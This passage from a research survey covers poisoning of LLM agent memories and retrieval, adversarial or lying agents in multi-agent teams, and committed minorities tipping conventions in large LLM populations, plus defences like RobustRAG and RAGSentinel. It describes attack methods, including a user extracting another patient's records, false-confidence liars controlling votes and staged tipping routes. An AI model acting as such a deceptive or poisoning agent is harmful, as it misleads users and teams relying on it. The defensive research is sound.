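The harm also continues as long as the entry stays in memory. An operator who found and deleted it after five of the 20 tasks, perhaps by checking the origin of each entry, would prevent about three-quarters of the expected harm.

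### Honest memories already present

An attacker's entry competes for retrieval with the entries an agent has already stored. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers questions from hospital records and keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the agent return another patient's data. For each new question, the agent retrieved the three stored entries with the closest wording.

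When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%, respectively.

The legitimate entries seem to have protected the two models in different ways. For GPT-4o-mini, they mostly kept the planted entries out of the context, since the share of attacks that reached it fell from 100% to 27%. For Llama, that share stayed close to 100%, but the model gave the right patient's data anyway. Sunil and colleagues think it was following the correct examples in its memory.

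In another experiment, raising the number of planted entries from two to four had no noticeable effect, because the genuine entries about the patient were still closer in wording to the question. Retrieving more entries made a much larger difference.

| Entries retrieved | Attack reached GPT-4o-mini's context | Success against GPT-4o-mini | Success against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
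| 5 | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 100% | 38% | 27% |

The memory held six honest entries and four planted ones, so an agent that retrieved ten read everything. Exposure was then as high as with an empty memory, but the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 38% of the time instead of 62%. The honest entries seem to have helped even when they no longer kept the planted ones from being retrieved. All these results come from one pair of patients, one question and 50 variants of the attack, so the percentages could be quite different for other questions.

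Sunil and colleagues expect such attacks to be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, but the size of the memory alone doesn't imply this. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, assistants retrieved false memories for at least 90% of related tasks even though genuine memories were in the same pool. Honest entries about other subjects do little to keep false ones from being retrieved, just as unrelated clean text does little to weaken the effect of a rare trigger in training data. In the hospital experiment, two of the honest entries concerned the same patient as the attack.

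## Adversarial members in small teams of agents

A false memory mainly misleads the agent that stored it, but in a team each agent's messages are inputs to the others. Unlike a planted document, a compromised member can also answer objections and send different messages to different members. Here the contamination fraction is the share of *Byzantine* members, whose messages may be wrong or inconsistent.

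### The one-third limit

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that n members can always reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1,

unless they can sign their messages. Four members can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and seven can tolerate two. Agreement here means that all honest members settle on the same value, and that if the member who sent out the value is honest, they settle on the value it sent.

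Three members can't tolerate even one. Suppose that agent A sends a decision to agents B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. B hears "approve" from A, but C reports having heard "reject". There are two possible explanations:

- A is honest and sent "approve" to both, and C is lying. B must approve, because honest members have to follow an honest sender.
- A is lying and sent "approve" to B and "reject" to C, and C is honest.

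B can't tell which is true, so it has to approve in both cases. If A is the liar, C hears "reject" from A and a report of "approve" from B. C would hear the same if A were honest and B were lying, so it has to reject. B and C, both honest, then make opposite decisions. Further messages don't help, because a liar can keep its messages consistent with either case. The proof extends to larger groups by dividing them into three blocks of at most f members and treating each block as one member.

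Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D share what A told them, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If A is honest, at most one report is false, so the majority matches what A said. If A is the liar, the other three are honest and see the same reports, so they reach the same decision. Signatures also solve the problem, because C can't forge a "reject" signed by A.

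The one-third limit assumes that a liar can tell different members different things. If a trusted program counts the votes, the team gets the right answer as long as most members are honest and know it. In most experiments with language models, a program counts the votes or every member sees the same messages, so the limit doesn't strictly apply. The theorem also assumes that members can't work out the right value for themselves, but language models often can.

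### One reader and six senders

The maths results from *TodyComm* quoted at the start show how much this ability helps. They measure the accuracy of one agent that reads messages from six others before answering. The adversaries among the six argue for a particular wrong answer in a confident, technical tone. The experiment used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and five sets of questions.

| What the agent reads | General knowledge (MMLU) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Science (OpenBookQA) | Medicine (MedQA) |
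|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6% | 90.8% | 86.9% | 84.0% | 65.2% |
| Six honest messages | 76.9% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 70.1% |
| Four honest, two adversarial | 69.0% | 70.9% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 61.2% |
| Three honest, three adversarial | 56.6% | 62.4% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 56.3% |
| Two honest, four adversarial | 45.9% | 50.0% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| One adversarial message only | 37.3% | 60.9% | 56.2% | 32.7% | 50.8% |

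Accuracy declines fairly steadily as the number of adversaries grows, with no sharp drop when they make up half the team. On general knowledge questions, the third adversary lowers accuracy by 12 points and the fourth by 11. Some questions probably take more adversaries than others before the team gets them wrong, which makes the overall decline more gradual.

With two adversaries, the agent does worse on all five sets than it does alone. Six honest messages had improved its score by at most six points, and not at all in maths. A team can therefore lose its whole advantage well before adversaries are in the majority.

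The honest messages still help when they are outnumbered. On four of the five sets, all except maths, the agent did better with four adversarial and two honest messages than with a single adversarial one.

Accuracy falls in a clearer step when the whole team makes the decision. In another test, six agents talked for four rounds, some turned hostile in the third or fourth round, and the system combined all six final answers. When every agent could talk to every other, accuracy on general knowledge was 64.9% with two adversaries, 46.6% with three and 41.4% with four. Most of this drop came when adversaries became half the team, as one would expect from a vote. The two science sets and the medical set had a similar step, while maths declined more evenly, from 81.0% to 75.5% to 66.3%.

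### Six malicious members out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported much greater resistance. The researchers arranged seven agents in various communication networks and made up to six of them malicious. Groups of conventional agents, whose answers the experimenters supplied directly, coped with at most two or three malicious members and always gave the wrong answer when there were more. With six malicious members, groups of language model agents still answered 70% to 90% of maths questions correctly, although the classical limit is two malicious members among seven agents. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' scepticism towards false messages.

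This doesn't contradict the theorem. With six Byzantine members out of seven, only one honest member is left, so it has no other honest member to disagree with. If it can solve the problem alone, it can be right whatever the others send.

The attack was also very weak. The malicious members were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model than the GPT-4o-mini used for the honest ones, and they had the same helpful instructions, with no instruction to deceive anyone. If all six had given wrong answers, at most 14% of the team's first answers could have been right, but 63% to 71% were. After discussion, 69% to 87% of the members' answers were right, so most of the "malicious" members had the right answer. The result shows that a team can work with six weaker members who are open to correction, but not that it can withstand six opponents.

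A second task used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The weaker model handled these badly, and only 23% to 34% of first answers were right. The group's answer was right on 80% to 90% of questions in three of the networks, but on only 10% to 30% in the other four. Each percentage comes from only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly.

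### Agreeing on a wrong value or never agreeing

A team can fail by agreeing on something wrong or by never agreeing at all. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) separates these two failures with a game. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group has 50 rounds to agree on one of these numbers. No number is better than another. Each agent must send the same message to everyone, and the game stops when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop.

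Consensus is *valid* if all honest agents then hold the same number and it is one of their starting numbers. If the game stops without meeting these conditions, consensus is *invalid*. If time runs out, there is no consensus.

Even without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for one with 8 billion. Larger groups reached valid consensus less often, in 46.6% of runs with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. A warning that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were.

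Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, so that the Byzantine fraction ranged from one-ninth to one-third. Invalid consensus remained rare at every fraction. Time-outs rose steeply with the first Byzantine agent, which was enough to make the success rate collapse.

The rules of the game partly explain this difference. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, so there was little reason to expect agreement on a wrong one. They could also hold up the vote. If they never vote to stop, ending the game requires votes from six of the eight honest agents when there is one Byzantine agent, seven when there are two, and all eight when there are three or four, in which case one hesitant honest agent can block the decision. An attacker who wanted the team to adopt a specific falsehood might cause fewer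 time-outs and more wrong agreements.

### One persuasive member

In some teams, one deceptive member is enough to cancel the benefit of working together. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, three models debated claims, with zero, one or two of them arguing for the most defensible wrong answer. On true-or-false claims, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a majority vote was right 73.4% of the time with no adversary, 57.3% with one and 36.9% with two.

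Mixture-of-Agents, in which another model reads the members' responses and writes a combined answer, was no safer. One adversary reduced its accuracy from 71.8% to 56.1%. Combining six answers from a single model scored 73.6%, so anyone who suspected an adversary would have done better without the council. Berdoz and colleagues cite a similar finding by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic that one deceptive agent can eliminate the gains from Mixture-of-Agents.

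One dishonest member can control a team if the rule for combining answers is badly chosen. Zheng and colleagues proposed weighting members by confidence. Each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this rule on teams of seven in which one member sent a weak model's answers and always claimed full confidence. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the four strongest members were right 78% of the time before discussion. After a discussion in which every member could communicate with every other, they were never right. The rule's breakdown point is one member, like the mean's, because one false claim of certainty outweighs any number of honest, less certain answers.

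Zheng and colleagues also built a version that estimates confidence from a model's internal activations. Falsely claiming certainty wouldn't directly raise this estimate, but the method requires access to the internals of every member's model, including the adversary's.

A lone adversary usually has less effect in a bigger team. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of 2 to 101 agents, each with one manipulated member, and found that the attack tended to succeed less often as the team grew.

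### Who talks to whom, and for how long

How much damage a given number of bad members does can depend heavily on their position in the network. Zheng and colleagues tested a star-shaped network, in which one central agent talks to all the others. With six weak members and one strong one, the group answered nine of the ten dangerous-sounding questions correctly when the strong member was in the centre, and one when it was at the edge.

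Adding links between members spreads whichever answers the combining rule favours. On those questions, connecting all the members let the weak ones learn from the strong one, and the group was right 80% of the time, compared with 20% when the members formed a chain. When the team included a liar and weighted answers by confidence, extra links made the team less accurate. In a test of common-sense questions that used GPT-5 for the strong members, 37% of the team's final answers were right in a sparser network and 14% in a fully connected one.

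A team's structure matters less when a bad member can act without persuading anyone. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) compromised one agent in teams of four with specialised roles, such as legal research and drafting. Averaged over ten models, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with a central coordinator and 47% when agents took turns in a fixed order or chose who went next. The coordinator made a large difference against instructions planted in tool results, which succeeded 27% of the time with a coordinator and 56% under the fixed order.

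Kavathekar and colleagues also tested colluding agents, and these attacks usually succeeded less often than attacks by one Byzantine agent. An attack didn't count as a success if only one of the colluding agents completed its part, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that a team is safer with more bad members.

Discussion lets honest members correct mistakes, but it also gives adversaries more chances to persuade them. In the three-member councils without adversaries, discussion corrected 1.1 answers for every one it made wrong on true-or-false claims, and 1.6 on questions with four options. With two adversaries, the honest member sometimes changed sides, so the corrupted share of the council's contributions rose slightly above two-thirds. One version of the method that weights members by past reliability was right 73.6% of the time using the whole discussion and 93.3% using only the opening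 answers.

### What robust rules recover

Three kinds of combining rule have greatly reduced the damage. The table compares each with a more vulnerable rule on the same kind of team. Both seven-agent results come from fully connected networks. The team with one adversary also had two weak but honest members.

| Team and task | Adversaries | Vulnerable rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, true-or-false claims | 1 | Majority vote: 57.3% | Learned reliability: 81.2% |
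| Three agents, true-or-false claims | 2 | Majority vote: 36.9% | Learned reliability: 89.2% |
| Six agents, general knowledge | 2 | All agents connected: 64.9% | Learned connections: 72.1% |
| Six agents, general knowledge | 4 | All agents connected: 41.4% | Learned connections: 64.7% |
| Seven agents, harder maths | 1 | Claimed confidence: 43.0% | Each agent scores the others: 80.0% |
| Seven agents, competition maths | 3 | Claimed confidence: 10.0% | Each agent scores the others: 93.3% |

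*Learned reliability* uses each member's record on about 25 questions with known answers. In its simplest form, for two possible answers, a member who is right with probability μ gets the weight

w = log(μ / (1 − μ)).

A member who is right 60% of the time has a weight of +0.4, and one who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.4. A vote with a negative weight counts against the answer it names, so accuracy can be higher with two adversaries than with one. Like Dawid–Skene estimation, the method can be fooled by an adversary that first builds up a good record, and it becomes much weaker if the corruption moves from member to member.

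In the method that *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes, each agent judges the others' answers for itself and ignores their stated confidence. It works as follows:

1. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It scores the answers it receives from its neighbours in the same way.
3. Among those that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of bad neighbours it is meant to withstand.
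4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the team repeats the process for several rounds.

The network needs enough links to stay connected after this filtering. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group. Otherwise the team could split into groups that ignore each other.

In a team of seven with four strong members, accuracy didn't fall as the number of adversaries rose from one to three. It was 83%, 87% and 93%, respectively. These figures come from only 30 problems, and the additional adversaries replaced weak members. The adversaries only repeated a weak model's answers. A skilfully argued falsehood would be a harder test, because the filter works only if the agents can recognise a bad answer. The method also needs many more model calls, with seven agents making 91 over six rounds, compared with seven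 for a single vote.

The rule doesn't always beat a vote without discussion. On the competition problems in the last row of the table, the four honest members, all GPT-5.6-sol, got every question right before the discussion. They were a majority, so an immediate vote would have scored 100% instead of 93.3%.

*TodyComm* trains a program to decide which agents should talk to each other and how much each agent's final answer should count. These decisions depend partly on whether an agent agrees with its neighbours and whether it has abandoned its original answer. When four of the six agents were adversaries, removing the check for abandoned answers lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 64.7% to 53.3%. The adversaries in this experiment started out honest, so abandoning their original answers gave them away. An agent that lied from the first round would probably be harder to detect.

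With four adversaries, limiting each agent to one incoming and one outgoing message raised accuracy from 64.7% to 70.6%. In larger teams, the share of adversaries seemed to matter more than team size. When about 60% of members were adversaries, accuracy stayed between 63% and 71% for teams of 6 to 20. When the number of reliable agents stayed at four, accuracy fell from 67% to 61% to 55% as adversaries increased from 6 to 11 to 16.

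## Committed minorities in large agent populations

In teams of six or seven agents, accuracy mostly fell step by step as the number of adversaries rose. In a large population, a small group may have little effect at one size but convert everyone at a slightly larger one, because each agent it converts starts to influence others. Here the contamination fraction is the share of agents that are *committed*, meaning that they promote one option whatever they hear from others. The *critical mass* is the smallest committed fraction that makes the whole population switch.

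### The naming game

Most of this research uses the *naming game*, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a word for something. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a version with two words, A and B. Each agent keeps a list containing A, B or both, and the game repeats three steps:

1. A randomly chosen speaker says a word from its list to a randomly chosen listener.
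2. If the listener also has that word, both agents delete the other word from their lists.
3. If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it.

At the start, a fraction p of the agents are committed to A, and the rest know only B. An ordinary agent drops B only after it hears A and then takes part in a successful exchange of A. If it takes part in a successful exchange of B in between, it goes back to knowing only B. When A is rare, this nearly always happens, so a very small committed group makes little progress. As more agents learn A, successful exchanges of A become more common, and conversion speeds up.

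### Why the old state disappears

Xie and colleagues used a *mean-field* calculation, which assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone and that the population is so large that luck averages out. Let a, b and c be the shares of all agents that are uncommitted and know only A, only B, or both. Adding up the effects of every possible meeting gives

da/dt = −ab + c² + ac + (3/2)pc

db/dt = −ab + c² + bc − pb.

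The population is in balance when both rates are zero. One solution is that everyone has switched to A. In any other, the share of agents that know B at all, z, must satisfy

z³ − (2 − p/2)z + 1 + p/2 = 0,

and the share that know only B is z². For small p, this equation has two usable solutions. One is a stable state, to which the population returns after a small disturbance. The other is a tipping state, and a population pushed past it goes over to A. Solving the equation for several values of p gives the following shares.

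| Committed agents (p) | Know only B in the stable state | Know only B in the tipping state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | no such state | no such state |

The two states move towards each other as p grows, and at 9.79% they merge and vanish. Just below that point, about 65% of agents still know only B. Just above it, the only remaining equilibrium has every agent using A, so the share that knows only B drops to zero. This is a true threshold, far below both one half and the one-third limit for Byzantine agreement.

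The figure of about 10% depends on these rules. According to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), it falls to about 7% if only the listener updates its list. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% when agents differ in how committed they are. In one simulation from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), where agents talk in groups and communicate imperfectly, a single committed agent among 327 overturned a convention.

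### Population size and time

In a finite population, chance can push the agents past the tipping state even when p is below the threshold. With 9% committed, the stable and tipping states are 17 percentage points apart. That is 17 agents in a population of 100, which a run of chance meetings could convert, but 1,700 in a population of 10,000. Xie and colleagues found that the time to switch grows exponentially with population size below the threshold and only logarithmically above it. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim found the same contrast in a broader family of naming games (*Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, 2014). In an experiment of fixed length, the threshold is therefore sharper in a large population than in a small one.

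The critical mass measured in an experiment depends partly on how long the experimenter waits. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents that move around a network while the others follow their local majority. In many settings the committed group always won eventually, so it was more useful to ask how long that took.

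### After the minority leaves

With no committed agents, everyone using A is just as stable as everyone using B. If a committed group converts the population from B to A and then leaves, no agent remembers B, so the population keeps using A. Reducing contamination from 10% to zero therefore doesn't reverse the change caused by raising it to 10%. Physicists call this *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

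A strong built-in preference can change this. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used a simpler game, in which an agent sees every other agent's opinion and then chooses one of two for itself. For nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

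where m is the first opinion's lead (the share supporting it minus the share opposing it), β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference. A population can stay trapped in the opinion it likes less only if β is above 1 and h is small enough. If β is 2, for instance, the trap exists only if agents become undecided before the opposing majority reaches about 63%. With the same β and no preference either way, their tipping formula gives a critical mass of about 16% of all agents.

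De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents to a population of 50 ordinary agents, all running the model Gemma 3 27B, and later removed the stubborn ones. When the choice was between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, 35 stubborn agents (41% of the total) reversed the majority, and it stayed reversed after they left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents (82%) had only a temporary effect. Lasting reversals were possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, compared with about 30% with a small GPT-5 model. An operator who finds and removes the compromised agents may therefore also have to reset the others.

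### Language models choose a word

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game. Both agents in a pair named a letter at the same time, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt usually listed the agent's last five encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population.

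Individual agents with no history showed no clear preference between Q and M, but whole populations usually settled on M. The bias came from how the models reacted to their histories. After playing M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. These asymmetries add up as agents influence one another.

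The researchers next filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added agents committed to the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the consensus on each letter.

| Model | Population | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
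| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the Llama 3.1 population abandoned Q without any committed agents. Its members occasionally tried M, and M then spread. Without a run with no contamination, an experimenter would have wrongly attributed the switch to committed agents. At the other extreme, overturning M among Llama 2 agents required a committed majority.

For comparison, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a naming experiment with 194 people in ten groups, where researchers added committed bots that made up 15% to 35% of each group. Flint Ashery and colleagues give the threshold for people as 25%. Their own percentages are coarse because one agent in 24 is about 4% of the population. They also ran each experiment only ten times, or three times for Llama 3.

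Because larger populations would be too expensive to run with live models, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model is to choose each word for every possible memory. With two words and five remembered encounters, there are only 1,365 possible memories, so a simulation can look up the probabilities instead of calling the model. In small simulated populations without committed agents, the word agreed on often depended on chance. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

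### Reaching a word through another word

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to measure the critical mass for every pair among eight emotion words in four open models. In simulated DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3% could replace "sadness" with "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. Populations switched from "trust" to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could reverse the switch. The critical mass approached a fixed value as populations grew, as expected from the mean-field argument.

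Because each pair has its own threshold, a population that resists a direct attack may be vulnerable to one in stages. Suppose that replacing A with B takes 40% of the agents, replacing A with C takes 15%, and replacing C with B takes 20%. A group of 20% can't replace A with B directly, but it can by first replacing A with C. The two thresholds added up to less than the direct one for fewer than 10% of the two-stage routes. Adding them makes sense if a different group carries out each stage. If one group carries out both, only the larger threshold matters, so a two-stage route is more likely to need a smaller group than a direct attack.

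The committed group doesn't always need to complete the first stage. In one simulated Qwen population where "surprise" was also available, a committed group needed 17% of the agents to replace "sadness" with "fear" directly. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting "surprise" and then switching to "fear". If it switched too early, the population went back to "sadness", and if it switched too late, "surprise" took over. Fewer than one in five transitions had any point at which switching would work.

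When three words were available and a direct attack could succeed, the committed group could often leave before the population had finished switching. But in 3% to 13% of cases, leaving too early let the third word win. A test that measures only whether the committed agents' own word wins would miss this failure.

### Who meets whom

All of these experiments let any agent meet any other, but contact in real populations is less even. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, hundreds of thousands of agents form highly hierarchical communities. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. They used recorded choices from four models and eleven pairs of words. They ran 200 simulations for each committed fraction and defined the critical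 mass as the smallest fraction with at least a 50% chance of flipping the population. The table gives the median critical mass over models, words and directions of change.

| Network | Committed agents have the most neighbours | Committed agents placed at random | Committed agents have the fewest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected hubs | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Similar numbers of neighbours | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

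How often agents meet committed agents seems to explain nearly all of the effect of placement. In the network with hubs, an agent has 8.6 neighbours on average, but the best-connected 2.5% have about 55 each. If the program picks links at random, as in the main simulations, those hubs are the partner in about 2.5% × 55 / 8.6, or 16%, of an average agent's meetings. The least-connected 35% have about four neighbours each, and the same calculation gives 17%. So whether the committed agents were 3%, 16% or 35% of the population, they were the partner in about one meeting in six. In the more even network, the share is about 13% for all three placements. These estimates use medians that pool very different cases, but they suggest that an operator should measure the share of messages that come from suspect agents rather than the share of agents that are suspect.

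The network also matters when the committed agents are placed at random. With Phi-4, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the favoured word was 28.8% when every agent could meet every other, but only 12.8% when each had four fixed neighbours. For GPT-4o, the figures were 16.6% and 12.2%. One plausible reason for the drop is that some agents happen to have several committed neighbours, switch early and then help to convert the rest. For Llama 3.1, however, the share rose from 23.7% to 30.7%, so a fully mixed test can either overestimate or underestimate the share needed in a sparser network.

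Some results were also far from the medians. In 15 combinations of model, words, network and placement, all with Llama, the old word collapsed with no committed agents. In 27 others, it collapsed only when at least 95% of the population was committed.

### Conventions and facts

In the naming game, no word is correct and an agent scores only by matching its partner, so following the majority is sensible. An agent answering a factual question has a reason to resist, and if it can work out or look up the answer, the committed group must also overcome that evidence. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, reliable knowledge would probably act like a large h, which removes the trapped state and lets the population recover once the attackers leave. The renewable energy result fits this idea, although it concerns a preference rather than a fact.

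Other features of these games may make the agents easier to convert. The players in the naming game can't recognise a partner they have met before, so they can't learn to ignore one that never changes its word. They also can't ask for reasons, and every uncommitted agent in a population uses the same model. The measured critical masses are therefore more relevant to choices where agreement itself is the goal, such as a message format, than to claims an agent can check. Many claims inside a company are in between. A customer's current discount is a fact, but if several hundred agents have to use it and none of them can open the contract, they may treat it like a convention.

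## How defences change the curve

Defences against contamination include removing compromised agents, filtering documents, checking where a memory came from, and changing how an agent combines what it reads. A defence can alter a dose-response curve in four ways, and may do so in several of them at once.

- It can lower exposure at a given dose, so that the agent reads less of what someone planted. Failure plotted against dose then falls, while failure plotted against exposure stays the same.
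- It can move the threshold to the right, so that failure stays rare up to a larger contaminated share and then jumps as before.
- It can flatten the curve, so that each extra bad input does less harm. The simulated robot's defence raised its scores, but they still fell as attacks became more frequent.
- It can turn wrong actions into abstentions. The agent may fail as often as before, but it no longer does what the attacker wants.

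*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with the second effect. A separate small model reads each of ten retrieved documents alongside the question, and the filter measures how each document changes that model's internal state. It then discards documents whose changes are far from the geometric median. Without a defence, one poisoned document made a Mistral model give the attacker's answer to 34% to 60% of questions, depending on the question set. With the filter, the rate stayed below 14% for up to two poisoned documents. The attacker's answers outnumbered the right ones only from about four of the ten, so the filter replaced early saturation with a threshold near one half.

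The filter also changed how the system failed. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it cut the attacker's answers from 40% to 4% with one poisoned document, but raised correct answers only from 53% to 63%. Most of the attacker's answers were replaced by other wrong answers or no answer. The system probably could not have answered many of these questions anyway, since its accuracy without any attack was 71%.

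Abstaining can stop a model from giving answers it knows. Fasolino's small Llama model was right 83.7% of the time with no documents, but abstained on every question when it received irrelevant ones. A filter that removes the false passages and leaves only irrelevant ones could therefore do worse than one that removes every passage.

### Answering from each passage separately

Quan and colleagues can guarantee their filter's results only if false documents look different from honest ones to the small model. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, offer a guarantee that holds whatever the bad passages contain. Their system, RobustRAG, works in three steps:

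1. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, in the simplest version with one passage each.
2. It asks the model the question once per group, and the model may reply "I don't know".
3. It combines the replies with a rule that limits how much any one of them can contribute. For multiple-choice questions, this rule is a majority vote.

The model reads each group of passages separately, so a contaminated passage can corrupt only the reply from its own group.

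Suppose an attacker inserts k′ passages into a list of k. These passages push the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages off the list and leave the other k − k′ unchanged. Each inserted passage can add at most one vote to the runner-up. If the leading answer among the remaining honest passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, no attack of this size can change the result.

Suppose ten honest passages, in rank order, lead to the replies A, A, A, B, A, none, A, B, A, none.

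| Inserted passages (k′) | Honest votes left for A | Honest votes left for B | Margin | Is A guaranteed to win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |

With four insertions, the attacker can give B five votes against A's four, so the guarantee for this question covers up to three bad passages out of ten. It would cover fewer if more of the honest passages were uninformative, because the useful passages have to outnumber the bad ones.

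Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the right answer is guaranteed. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of a given size. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with ten passages, it fell gradually as the number of bad passages rose, and reached zero at five.

Free-text answers need a different rule, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same reply. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the replies, and another adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word for each group of passages. With one bad passage in ten, the keyword version had a certified accuracy of 38% on questions about recent news. Its accuracy was 72% under each of two actual attacks, compared with 5% and 16% for the undefended system. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack must therefore be between 38% and 72%.

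Larger groups give the model more passages to draw on for each reply but weaken the guarantee. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so two bad passages can corrupt half of the replies. With all ten in one group, the system is ordinary retrieval again, and one bad passage may be enough to corrupt the answer.

### The cost in clean performance

Xiang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on short questions. The word-probability version lost seven points on the news questions with Mistral, but using groups of three removed that loss. The loss was larger for long answers. The keyword version lowered the score for written biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100.

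Quan and colleagues later tested RobustRAG on other questions and found larger losses. The table shows accuracy with no attack, first without a defence and then with RobustRAG.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71% → 64% | 82% → 87% | 73% → 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% → 67% | 86% → 79% | 76% → 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% → 63% | 77% → 76% | 71% → 55% |

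The losses are largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. A model that reads one passage at a time can't connect those facts. Quan and colleagues' own filter lets the model read the documents it keeps together, but Llama still lost 7 to 15 points, much more than the "negligible" loss they describe.

Whether such a defence improves overall accuracy depends on how common attacks are. On HotpotQA with Mistral, one poisoned document lowers the undefended system's accuracy from 73% to 38%, while RobustRAG stays at 57%. If a share p of questions has a poisoned document, the undefended system's accuracy is 73 − 35p percent, which drops below 57% only when p exceeds about 46%. For Quan and colleagues' filter, the break-even point is about 17%. But this comparison counts all errors equally, and an answer that an attacker chose may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.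 RobustRAG halved the share of attacked questions that received the attacker's answer, from 60% to 30%.

Defences may reduce accuracy partly because they make a model read in an unfamiliar way. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, put all the documents into one prompt but stopped the model from using one document while processing another. The model could still combine them when it wrote its answer. Clean accuracy fell, but brief fine-tuning fully restored it.

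### Keeping planted documents out of the results

No way of combining passages helps once every retrieved passage is planted, as happened with five planted passages for every question in Dahal and Xiong's experiment. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes defences that aim to lower exposure to planted passages. Many search engines represent each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. An attacker can add text to a document to increase this similarity.

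RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and embeds each one. It then averages the embeddings in every combination of k fragments. Each combination gives its own list of search results, and RAGPart retrieves the documents that appear on the most lists. If the added text affects only a few fragments, most combinations contain little of it.

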